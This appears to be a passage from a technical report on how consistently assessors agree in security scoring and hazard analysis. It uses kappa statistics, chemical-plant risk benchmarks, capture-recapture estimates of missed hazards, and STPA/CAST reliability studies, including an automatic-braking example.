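The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, and the assessors achieved 41 per cent of it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By the same calculation, random assignment would produce agreement to within one level 68 per cent of the time, so the assessors' 96.7 per cent is less impressive than it sounds.

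This version of kappa treats a gap between 0 and 1 as being just as bad as a gap between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps larger penalties. As Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) explain in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, it compares the average penalty in the data with the average penalty expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (observed average penalty) / (expected average penalty)

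Linear weights use the number of levels between the two scores as the penalty, and quadratic weights use its square. With a penalty of 1 for every disagreement, the formula gives ordinary kappa again. For the 30 pairs of scores, the results are:

| Penalty for scores d levels apart | Observed average | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any disagreement | 0.400 | 0.680 | 0.41 |
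| d (linear) | 0.433 | 1.038 | 0.58 |
| d² (quadratic) | 0.500 | 1.838 | 0.73 |

Squaring the penalties raises kappa from 0.58 to 0.73 because it increases the average penalty expected from random assignment more than the observed average. Eleven of the 12 actual disagreements are gaps of one level, and the square of 1 is 1, so squaring changes only one penalty and raises the observed average by 15 per cent. Random assignment would produce many gaps of two or three levels, whose penalties grow to 4 and 9, so the expected average rises by 77 per cent.

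Huang and colleagues describe these values as moderate to substantial agreement, using the names of two bands on a common scale. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such labels, partly because they are subjective. The choice of weights can also change the label. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI, and kappa was 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74 depending on the weights. The raters had committed to quadratic weights before comparing their scores, but with so few items, changing one rating would have moved the quadratic kappa by about 0.13.

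For a study of agreement, Vanbelle and colleagues recommend linear weights along with a measure that doesn't correct for chance, such as the average distance between scores. Here the average distance is 0.43 levels, which a manager can understand without knowing statistics. They recommend quadratic weights for studying how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items, which depends on the items included. A third project, cassava-example, scored 0 on all 15 controls. If B had rescored it and also given 15 zeros, exact agreement would have risen to 73 per cent and quadratic kappa to 0.80, even though neither assessor would have become better at judging the difficult cases.

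### The same raw agreement with different kappas

Suppose two assessors each judge 50 controls and either accept or reject them. They disagree on eight, and each assessor is the one who accepts in four of those. We can compare a case in which they accept most controls with one in which they accept half:

| | Mostly acceptances | Half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 21 |
| Both reject | 2 | 21 |
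| Only A accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Only B accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 79% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

When each assessor accepts 44 of 50 controls, the expected agreement is (44 × 44 + 6 × 6)/2,500, or 0.789. With an observed agreement of 0.84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. When each accepts 25, the expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.68.

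Raw agreement measures how often two assessors give the same verdict, and in both cases they differ on about one control in six. Kappa measures how well they agree on which controls are good and which are bad. If one assessor rejects a control in the first case, the other also rejects it only 2 times in 6, compared with 21 times in 25 in the second. An assurance manager who relies on rejections to catch weak controls should worry about the first case despite the 84 per cent agreement. But the low kappa doesn't prove that the assessors were careless. There may have been so few bad controls that a handful of borderline ones made up most of the rejections.

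Real data can also combine high agreement with a low kappa. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an automated judge scored 57 responses to medical cases twice with identical settings. The responses came from two language models and a board of rheumatologists. The two runs agreed on risk level 88 per cent of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.16, probably because the judge gave nearly all the responses the same level. The runs agreed slightly less often on compliance with policy, 84 per cent of the time, but kappa was 0.79.

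Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, recommend reporting other figures alongside kappa, including separate rates of agreement for acceptances and rejections. In their example, two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs before breeding. The examiners agreed on 88 per cent of the eyes, but kappa was 0.18 and agreement on rejections was 22 per cent.

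Some statisticians prefer to replace kappa with a measure that depends less on the balance between categories. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) compare several of these in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* and recommend the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared joint counts by the sum of the products of the assessors' totals. For the 50 controls, it gives 0.81 in the case with mostly acceptances and 0.71 in the balanced case, reversing kappa's order. Because the choice of measure can determine which pair of assessors looks more reliable, it would be safer for a manager to ask for the four counts.

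### How uncertain the figures are

The assessors' scores matched exactly in 18 of 30 cases, which gives a wide 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of agreement, from about 42 to 75 per cent. The interval for unweighted kappa is also wide, at roughly 0.15 to 0.67.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 30 cases as independent. The same 15 controls were scored on both projects, and the assessors disagreed on three of them (vulnerability scanning, release hashes and incident response) both times. Kowalska and colleagues describe the same problem when examiners grade both eyes of each dog. The intervals also can't be used to predict how a different pair of assessors would do, since only one pair took part.

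*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, used a stronger design. Eight participants from universities and industry applied the original rater's severity rubric after practising on two examples that did not count. The researchers also set a minimum in advance for the lower end of the confidence interval for agreement. The participants chose the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This result cannot be compared directly with the 60 per cent above because the items and scales differ.

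### Whether one-level differences matter

Huang and colleagues conclude that differences between assessors are unlikely to dominate the final feasibility levels, because nearly all the differences are only one level. That would be reasonable if the program averaged the scores, but a one-level difference can change a decision when it crosses a threshold.

Suppose a buyer requires every control to reach a minimum score. With the 30 published pairs of scores, the two assessors' verdicts would compare as follows:

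| Minimum score to pass | Different verdicts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 30 | 77% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 5 of 30 | 83% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 of 30 | 97% | 0.65 |

A one-level difference between assessors matters most at a minimum of 1, where it separates a weak safeguard from none. Standard weights cannot reflect this because they penalize a one-level gap equally across the scale. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of ratings of how hospital staff treat patients, makes the same criticism and uses weights that depend on position.

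For each attack technique, the framework's designers mark some defences as core, meaning that nothing else can make up for their absence. If any core defence has a strength of 0, the program gives the technique the highest feasibility level. Seven of the 12 disagreements were between 0 and a higher score.

Huang and colleagues suggest access control and request limits as natural core defences against attacks that abuse a model's public interface. Suppose one such technique has only these core defences, and each depends on the single control of the same name. For KServe, A scored the two controls 2 and 1, which gives the technique a feasibility level of 2. B scored each control one level lower, at 1 and 0, which raises the feasibility level to 3 and moves the technique into the highest category.

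In other cases a disagreement would have no effect, because the program judges the core defences by the weakest one. For attacks through outside software components, Huang and colleagues name release hashes, version pinning and a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) as natural core defences. Both assessors gave both projects 0 for the bill of materials. If all three defences are core, such an attack technique gets the highest level from either assessor, however they score the hashes. How often a disagreement changes the result therefore depends on the other scores, and cannot be determined from the share of one-level differences alone.

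Huang and colleagues do not report running the program on B's scores, which would have tested their inference. Their baseline matches A's scores in all 30 cases, including the five where B scored lower. Their rule for disagreements is to inspect the evidence again and keep the lower score if the evidence remains ambiguous. Either the second inspection supported A's score in all five cases, or the baseline does not include its results.

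The changes that the framework is meant to detect can also be small. In one experiment, the team added a bill of materials and automatic code scanning to a copy of KServe. This raised the bill of materials score from 0 to 2 and the scanning score from 0 to 3, and lowered the feasibility of one of 54 techniques. B had already given KServe a 2 for scanning, so by B's scoring the scanning improvement would have been one level instead of three.

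### Repeatable rules and human scores

The program that converts scores into feasibility levels always produces the same levels from the same scores. Huang and colleagues also used a solver to prove four properties of the program for every possible set of scores. Every intermediate and final value stays on the scale from 0 to 3, every technique gets a level, the rules apply in the intended order, and a stronger control never makes an attack more feasible. The solver found no counterexample in 302 checks.

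These proofs cover everything that happens after an assessor enters the scores. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, two people using the same rubric and files gave different scores in 12 of 30 cases. This contradicts their further claim that, with a fixed rubric and fixed files, the files determine the scores and leave nothing to discretion.

The rules also contain human choices, though written down, about which controls support each defence and whether one control can make up for another. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as irreplaceable, all 54 techniques received the highest level in all five projects, and strengthening eight controls did not change this. Assessors using that version of the rules would easily agree, but their results would not distinguish a well-protected project from an unprotected one.

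Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which applies a fixed formula to eight human judgements about a software flaw to calculate its severity from 0 to 10. One judgement is whether an attack requires a user to do something, such as open a file. For a serious flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet, changing this answer from no to yes can lower the score from 9.8 to 8.8, and so from "critical" to "high". Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users to score common types of flaw and found that they answered this question and two others inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of this group gave different severity ratings.

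In the main survey, 80 per cent of users considered CVSS useful, even though 85 per cent considered it inconsistent. A fixed formula makes disagreements easier to trace. If two assessors get different results, at least one of their inputs must differ, and they can find it by comparing their answers line by line.

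## Several teams analysing the risks of the same plant or system

The assessors of KServe and vLLM scored the same 15 controls. In a hazard analysis, each team also has to write the list of things to assess, so the teams have more to disagree about. Some of the most detailed comparisons of independent teams come from chemical plants and a defence project. None of them was about machine learning, but they directly test whether teams agree. Like those teams, people who assess learned systems search for hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and work out how much harm it could do.

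### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

In the EU-funded ASSURANCE project, seven teams independently analysed the risks of the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compare the results in *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (2002). They worked for the project's two coordinators, Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

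The store supplies a fertiliser plant. It holds up to 15,000 tonnes of ammonia in a refrigerated tank at −33 °C and up to 100 tonnes in each of ten pressurised tanks. Ammonia arrives by ship, truck and pipeline. If a tank or pipe breaks, toxic gas can drift over the surrounding area.

All seven teams received the same documents and had one chance to visit the site. When a team asked the plant's staff a question, the coordinators sent the answer to all the teams. But the teams chose their own methods, software and failure data. The project therefore tested more than repeatability across assessors, because the methods also differed between teams.

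Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams searched for hazards in exactly the same way. Some worked backwards from accidents, some worked forwards from equipment failures, and some used checklists based on past accidents. Each team selected some accident scenarios that others left out, but all found the most severe ones. The teams also meant different things by "catastrophic" and "likely", so comparing their labels alone would have been misleading. For the next stage, they agreed on 11 reference scenarios so that every team would make numerical estimates for the same events.

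### How often accidents would happen

Six teams estimated how often each event would occur. For the rupture of a certain 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was once in 2,500 years and the lowest was once in 50 million years, a 20,000-fold difference.

One reason was that the teams had counted different lengths of pipe. Analysts usually calculate the frequency of a rupture like this:

frequency = failure rate per metre per year × length × fraction of the year in use

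Team 4 counted 50 metres of the 8-inch pipe that brings ammonia to the store, and team 1 counted 966 metres. Both used a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷, so team 4 got 5 × 10⁻⁶ ruptures a year and team 1 got 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, 19 times as many. The coordinators then asked all the teams to assume 10 metres of pipe, in use for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. With these assumptions, teams 1 and 4 both got 10⁻⁷ × 10 × 0.91, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Team 7's result was still five times lower because it had used a failure rate five times lower.

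The coordinators also fixed the number of ship and truck deliveries and the number of pressurised tanks in use. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after these changes:

| What breaks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant | 12 | 19 |
| 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch pipe | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe at a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
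| Ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The median of these ratios fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the estimates now differed by a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck unloading arm. This slightly understates the spread, because four ratios were still above 100.

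One of the four ratios, the one for the truck's tank, rose sharply, probably because of a mistake. Team 5's original figure is consistent with its tank failure rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year and trucks being on site for 10 hours a year. The common assumption of 15 hours would raise the figure to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the published value is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. With 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ instead, the ratio would be 80.

The ratio for the truck unloading arm is so high because of team 3, which considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects a flange badly. Generic failure data existed only for a broken arm. The analysts had to guess the other three frequencies, and their guesses dominated the total. Without team 3, the ratio would be 40. Lauridsen and colleagues consider its estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and they may be right. But teams that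 leave out every cause they have no data for will also agree better with each other, and they could all be too optimistic.

Teams using the same data source still had to judge which figure to use. Two teams took a failure rate for the refrigerated tank from the same source but picked figures that differed by a factor of 50.

The six teams agreed better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. Eight of the scenarios have an estimate from every team. Before the coordinators fixed any inputs, all six teams ranked a rupture of the truck's tank as the least likely of these eight, and four ranked a failure of the ship unloading arm as the most likely. The average rank correlation between two teams works out at 0.62, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The teams agreed less about the scenarios in between. One team ranked the truck unloading arm first, and two others ranked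 it sixth.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, instead of estimating frequencies. By this count, a rupture of the truck's tank was among the most likely accidents, although the other six teams considered it very unlikely. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, such differences arose because the seventh team counted the barriers against an accident without considering how strong each one was.

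### How much harm they would do

The teams also calculated how far from each accident the air would contain 6,200 parts per million of ammonia, a concentration that kills about 1 per cent of people who breathe it for 30 minutes. For a ruptured ship's tank in a light wind, their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Risk analysts still had a poor understanding of how liquid ammonia behaves on water, and the teams' assumptions about how much of it would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 per cent.

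For the refrigerated tank, the main problem was the wording of the scenario. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof broke. The resulting distances ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important cause of uncertainty, above failure data and the choice of computer model.

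Planners use such results to decide how close to a plant people may live. Under Dutch rules at the time, a new plant could not expose a person who stayed in one place all year to a risk of death above one in a million. Five teams produced maps of this risk that could be compared. The average radius of the one-in-a-million zone ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a difference of about a factor of two. The teams differed more under the limit for existing plants, which was one in 100,000. The radius of that zone ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, a difference of about a factor of ten.

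A second Dutch limit covered accidents with many victims. It allowed 10 deaths at a frequency of once in 100,000 years. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, so every team found that the plant exceeded the limit. However, the coordinators had invented a dense population close to the plant to make differences between the teams visible. For a plant closer to the limit, estimates this far apart could easily lead to opposite verdicts.

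Analysts may differ less in ordinary work than they did in the project, because a consultant would normally talk to the plant's staff much more and could ask, for example, how long a pipe is. A client who hires only one team, however, cannot see how much different teams' answers would vary. That team may give an error range, but Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's own range was much narrower than the range of answers across the teams.

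### Prescribing the method

In an earlier European exercise than ASSURANCE, in the 1980s, 11 teams analysed an ammonia store with undersea and underground pipelines. According to JRC, the aims included assessing the uncertainties in risk analysis and contributing towards common approaches. According to the EU's research database, CORDIS, one participant, Technica, planned to analyse the plant twice with the same software, once mainly with default settings and once with more manual preparation of the data. Comparing the two analyses can show how much of the result depends on the analyst's effort rather than the tool.

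A Dutch exercise produced much closer results. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five tools, each a combination of a method and software, on an imaginary plant with toxic and flammable substances. Ale and colleagues asked all participants to follow the "coloured books", a set of Dutch guidelines for calculating risks. The results were largely within one order of magnitude, which they consider a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises.

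Every participant still departed from the guidelines somewhere, whether because their software required it, because they found an instruction impractical, or because they preferred another method on principle. Ale and colleagues expected the same in practice, because the law did not require anyone to follow the books and authorities were unlikely to notice departures. They thought further improvement would be difficult without making the books compulsory.

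There is fairly good evidence that a prescribed method narrows the spread between teams' results, though not that it makes them more accurate. In the Dutch exercise, the participants' frequencies and consequences differed little for events that the books covered, and differed more where the method was less well established. The ASSURANCE teams also agreed better on most pipe ruptures once they used the same inputs. The closer overall agreement in the Dutch exercise is less convincing evidence that the guidelines helped, because the plant was different from the ammonia stores and the tools were all available in one country, so their users may have had similar habits anyway.

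A common tool does not have the same effect if people can choose its inputs. In *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007), reviewers from central and eastern European countries judged a finished risk analysis instead of writing their own. The plant had a tank wagon of sulphur dioxide and a store of ethanol. The organisers put each reviewer's preferred values into the same program and got considerably different risk estimates. Fabbri and colleagues found that opinions varied no less than in the earlier exercises, even though everyone started from the same analysis.

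The reviewers also agreed on some points where they may have been wrong. For the worst accident, a catastrophic rupture of the wagon, they consistently wanted a frequency about 100 times higher than the original. The consultant responsible for the original frequencies replied that some of the reviewers' values were unrealistic and that existing data probably would not support them. Few reviewers paid attention to how quickly an operator would react to a leak, although a later calculation showed that the final risk was more sensitive to this reaction time than to other parameters.

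### Hazard lists from identical plants and rival companies

Companies sometimes operate the same process at several sites, and a separate team usually analyses each one. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared such hazard studies for two processes. They found that a given hazard was just as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the plants, because, as they acknowledge, supposedly identical plants rarely are. A pump that only one site has can cause a hazard that the other teams were right to omit. The result shows that a company should not rely on one site's study for all its plants, but it doesn't show how much of the variation came from the analysts.

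*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives exact counts of the hazards identified by two companies competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements under the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three related safety tasks. But each company was designing its own solution, so some hazards could apply to only one design.

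An independent safety auditor compared the two hazard lists halfway through the project phase. A different auditor, who did not know the earlier results, compared them again at the end:

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Company 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Overlap (on both ÷ on at least one) | 39% | 76% |

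Some of the differences at the midpoint concerned ordinary hazards, such as excessive vibration, which only one company listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other listed. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the lists became more alike as the analyses matured. The change of auditor could also have contributed, because matching hazards takes judgement. Company 1 listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals as separate hazards, while company 2 wrote "human error". An auditor could count this as one match, three matches or none. If the first auditor had matched five more pairs, the overlap at the midpoint would have been 53 per cent instead of 39.

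The companies gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they both identified. Their ratings were one category apart for seven hazards, two categories apart for three, and three categories apart for the remaining two, which one company rated negligible and the other catastrophic. Differences between the designs explained some of these gaps. For instance, one company used more toxic materials than the other.

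### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose team A lists 30 hazards, team B lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists. Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 hazards, and the overlap is 12/42, or 29 per cent. We cannot calculate Cohen's kappa, because it also requires the number of hazards that neither team listed.

Caseley and colleagues estimate this number with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If the second catch includes 40 per cent of the tagged animals, it probably includes about 40 per cent of all the animals. Team B found 12 of team A's 30 hazards, which is also 40 per cent. If B found 40 per cent of all hazards, then its 24 hazards are 40 per cent of the total, and the total is 60. In general:

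estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) / shared hazards = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

Since the teams found 42, both of them missed about 18.

This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose a system has 20 obvious hazards, which each team finds 90 per cent of the time, and 80 subtle ones, which each team finds 15 per cent of the time. On average, each team finds 18 obvious and 12 subtle hazards, or 30 altogether. Both teams find the same 18 hazards on average (16.2 obvious and 1.8 subtle). The formula then gives (30 × 30)/18 = 50, half the true total of 100. Together the teams find 42 different hazards, so the estimate implies that they miss 8, when they actually miss 58.

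The estimate is also too low if the teams talk to each other or use the same checklist, because they then find more of the same hazards than independent teams would. It is too high if the teams deliberately look in different places, for example if one concentrates on software and the other on maintenance. It is also too high if the auditor fails to match hazards that the teams worded differently, or if the teams analyse different designs.

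For the two defence companies, the formula estimates a total of 67.5 hazards at the midpoint, including about 11 that neither company had found. At the end it estimates 46.9, including about one that both had missed. This second estimate is probably too low, because the companies used similar methods and could easily have overlooked the same hazards, although the differences between their designs raise the estimate. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete, but a high one is a good reason to keep looking if the teams had the same method, scope and design.

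Accident records provide another check. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments in which Suokas (1985) measured how many of the hazards in accident reports a method had identified. HAZOP had identified 71 per cent. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. But accident reports contain only hazards that have already caused an accident, so this comparison cannot show how many remain unknown.

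### What applies to learned systems

The problems with pipe lengths and "catastrophic rupture" have close equivalents in machine learning. Two teams analysing the pedestrian network could disagree because they draw the system boundary or define a missed pedestrian differently. They could settle these points before they start, as the ASSURANCE coordinators did for the pipes. Auditors can also compare hazard lists for a learned system as they can for a vehicle, whether the teams used HAZOP or STPA. Pooling the lists would capture hazards that only one team found.

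The ASSURANCE teams' failure rates differed by large factors, even though the chemical industry has decades of records on failures such as pipe breaks. Assessors of a new neural network have no comparable records, and retraining can change which inputs the network gets wrong, so figures from an older version may not apply. The teams' agreement on the most severe accidents may not carry over to machine learning, because some teams relied on checklists from past accidents, and assessors of a new use of machine learning have few accidents to learn from.

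Assessors of learned systems have an important advantage, because they can settle some disagreements by testing. Two teams that disagree about how often a frozen network misses pedestrians at dusk can collect new pictures and run it again, whereas teams assessing an ammonia tank can't break a thousand tanks to find out whose estimate was right. This works only for conditions that the teams can photograph or simulate realistically.

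## Analysts and language models applying the same hazard analysis method

The ASSURANCE teams and the two defence companies chose for themselves how to search for hazards. Analysts might agree more if they all used a method that specified the questions for each step. STPA comes close, because its analysts ask the same few questions about every command in a system. But they first have to draw a diagram of the system, and the diagram determines which commands they ask about.

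### STPA on an automatic braking system

Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians. A camera takes ten pictures a second, the pedestrian network labels each one, and an ordinary program applies the brakes after three "pedestrian" labels in a row. The driver can also press the brake pedal or switch automatic braking off.

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA because older methods look mainly for broken parts, while accidents can also happen when parts that all work as designed interact badly. Diemert and Weber describe STPA's four steps in their paper on self-adaptive systems.

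The analyst begins by listing losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. According to the STPA Handbook, which the Eclipse Foundation quotes, it can be an injury but also property damage or a loss of reputation, so two analysts may already differ here. Our analyst includes only injuries to pedestrians and to people in vehicles. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. The car has two:

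- H1: the car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.
- H2: the car brakes hard for no reason.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, the commands sent down to those processes and the feedback sent back up. The braking program is a controller. Its commands, which STPA calls control actions, are to apply the brakes and to release them.

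The third step is to go through every control action with a set of guide phrases and ask when it would be unsafe. For applying the brakes, the analyst might write:

| Guide phrase | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The program does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path | H1 |
| Provided | The program brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind | H2 |
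| Too early or too late | The program brakes when the car can no longer stop before the pedestrian | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The program releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian | H1 |

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The program might fail to brake because the network mislabels a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. Or a pedestrian might walk behind railings, so that the label keeps changing and the program never counts three in a row, even though no part has broken. The analyst might then require the program to brake after three "pedestrian" labels in any five pictures, but it would also brake for more false alarms, which makes H2 more likely.

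### How the drawing changes the list

Suppose two analysts draw the control structure of this car. Analyst A treats the network as a sensor, because it detects whether a pedestrian is present. Analyst B treats it as a controller, because its output makes the program brake. Analyst B also includes in the structure the engineers who retrain the network and install new weights.

| Controller | Control actions | Drawn by A | Drawn by B |
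|---|---|---|---|
| Braking program | apply brakes, release brakes | 2 | 2 |
| Driver | press brake pedal, switch automatic braking off | 2 | 2 |
| Network | report a pedestrian | – | 1 |
| Engineers | install new weights | – | 1 |
| Questions (control actions × 4 guide phrases) | | 16 | 24 |

Both drawings are legitimate. According to Diemert and Weber, analysts can adjust the level of detail to suit the analysis, and many published examples leave out sensors.

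If every question produces one unsafe control action and the analysts give identical answers to the 16 questions they share, their lists overlap by 16/24, or 67 per cent. Some findings differ only in where they appear. B lists "the network reports the pedestrian too late" in the third step, while A would probably find the same problem in the fourth step as a cause of late braking. Counting the four findings about the network as matches raises the overlap to 20/24, or 83 per cent.

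A has no reason to look for the other four findings, which concern the engineers. For example, the engineers might install new weights that miss more children than the old ones did. Only B's analysis would require a test before each installation.

Diemert and Weber try to reduce such differences for self-adaptive systems, which have one part that does the work and another that changes the first part's settings. An example would be a car with software that adjusts the automatic brakes to the weather. They give analysts a fixed order for drawing the control structure:

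1. Draw the working part, the adapting part, and what passes between them.
2. Add the controllers and processes inside the working part.
3. Add outside commands and disturbances.
4. Add the connections through which the adapting part observes and changes the working part.
5. Divide the adapting part into components that monitor, analyse, plan and execute.
6. Add the knowledge that these components share.

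Analysts then classify each adaptation by its effect on safety. Adaptations in the mildest class don't affect any safety function. In the most demanding class, nobody can show in advance that the new settings are safe, so the system has to assess them while it runs. The class determines a minimum set of conditions for the analysts to consider, which Diemert and Weber call analysis obligations.

Diemert and Weber argue that the fixed steps and obligations make the analysis more repeatable. This is plausible, because two analysts could no longer disagree about whether to draw the weather software separately. But analysts can still choose whether to draw sensors, outside disturbances and even the controllers inside the working part. Classifying the adaptation also takes judgement. If the weather software can choose only between approved settings, one analyst may think every setting is safe in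 all weather, while another thinks one is safe only on dry roads. They would put the adaptation in different classes and so have different obligations.

Since Diemert and Weber did not test the method with several independent analysts, they provide no evidence about how much it improves repeatability.

### Tests with human analysts

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) had participants apply STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS on two occasions. EAST-BL is used to analyse what happens when links between tasks, people or information break. Net-HARMS is used to identify the risks of individual tasks and the new risks that emerge when those risks interact. Hulme and colleagues measured stability by comparing participants' analyses over time, and accuracy by comparing them with a reference analysis. Participants identified the most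 risks with STPA, but stability and accuracy were weak to moderate for all three methods and did not differ significantly between them.

Comparing two analyses by the same analyst measures a person's repeatability across runs. It doesn't directly show whether two analysts agree, but an analyst whose results change between occasions can hardly match a colleague's results every time.

Researchers in this field often summarise such comparisons with the Matthews correlation coefficient. They count the risks on both lists (H, for hits), those only on the first (F, for false alarms), those only on the second (M, for misses), and those on neither (R, for correct rejections). The coefficient is:

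MCC = (H × R − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M))

A value of 1 means identical lists, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose an analyst picks 30 of 100 possible risks on each of two occasions, and 15 risks are on both lists. Then H, F and M are all 15, R is 55, and the coefficient is (825 − 225)/2,100, or 0.29. On a common scale, 0.2 is weak, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is strong, so an analyst who repeats half of the first list can score between weak and moderate.

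The coefficient also depends on how many possible risks the researchers count. If they counted 1,000 instead of 100, the same two lists would give 0.48. Comparing coefficients from studies that used different tasks is therefore risky.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compared analysts with each other, using the March 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The study tested three methods, including CAST, which rests on the same theory as STPA but explains an accident that has already happened. Thirty safety practitioners analysed the crash twice, four weeks apart, under exam conditions and with an hour for each method. The researchers then compared the second analyses of ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

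The participants received a finished control structure diagram with 14 control and feedback links and a list of 17 factors that contributed to the crash, so they did not have to draw the structure or find the causes themselves. For each factor, they decided which link it belonged to and what type of failure it was. The table shows the hit rate for CAST, H/(H + M), which is the share of answers in one analysis that also appear in the other.

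| Decision | Compared with own earlier analysis (mean) | Compared with another analyst (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Which link a factor belongs to | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| What type of failure it was | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Both together | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The researchers wanted at least 0.8. CAST still did significantly better between analysts than the other two methods, AcciMap and AcciNet, which both had a median of 0.42.

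Participants did not match their own earlier answers any more closely than the ten matched each other. If each analyst had a settled personal way of applying the method, we would expect them to match their own answers more closely. The disagreement may therefore come more from people deciding unclear cases differently each time than from lasting differences between them. The comparison is rough, though, because the ten were more experienced than the group as a whole and had already completed a second round of training.

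Analysts would probably agree less in a real analysis, where they would also have to draw the diagram and find the factors. But only two of the 30 participants rated their expertise in the theory or method behind CAST as medium or high, so specialists with more time might do better.

In an experiment at the University of Stuttgart, described in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), participants did have to find the content themselves. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and STPA, each on a different system. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. The groups had two hours per task to write software safety requirements. For each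 system, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured what share of all the groups' requirements each group wrote, and what share of the different requirement types it covered.

| Technique | Share of requirements, mean (standard deviation) | Types covered, three groups | Minutes, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% (6) | 30%, 30%, 60% | 88 (9) |
| FMEA | 33% (3) | 50%, 60%, 80% | 94 (5) |
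| STPA | 44% (4) | 60%, 70%, 80% | 116 (4) |

The individual results for types covered are not in the paper, but they can be deduced from its means, medians and standard deviations if each result is a multiple of 10 per cent.

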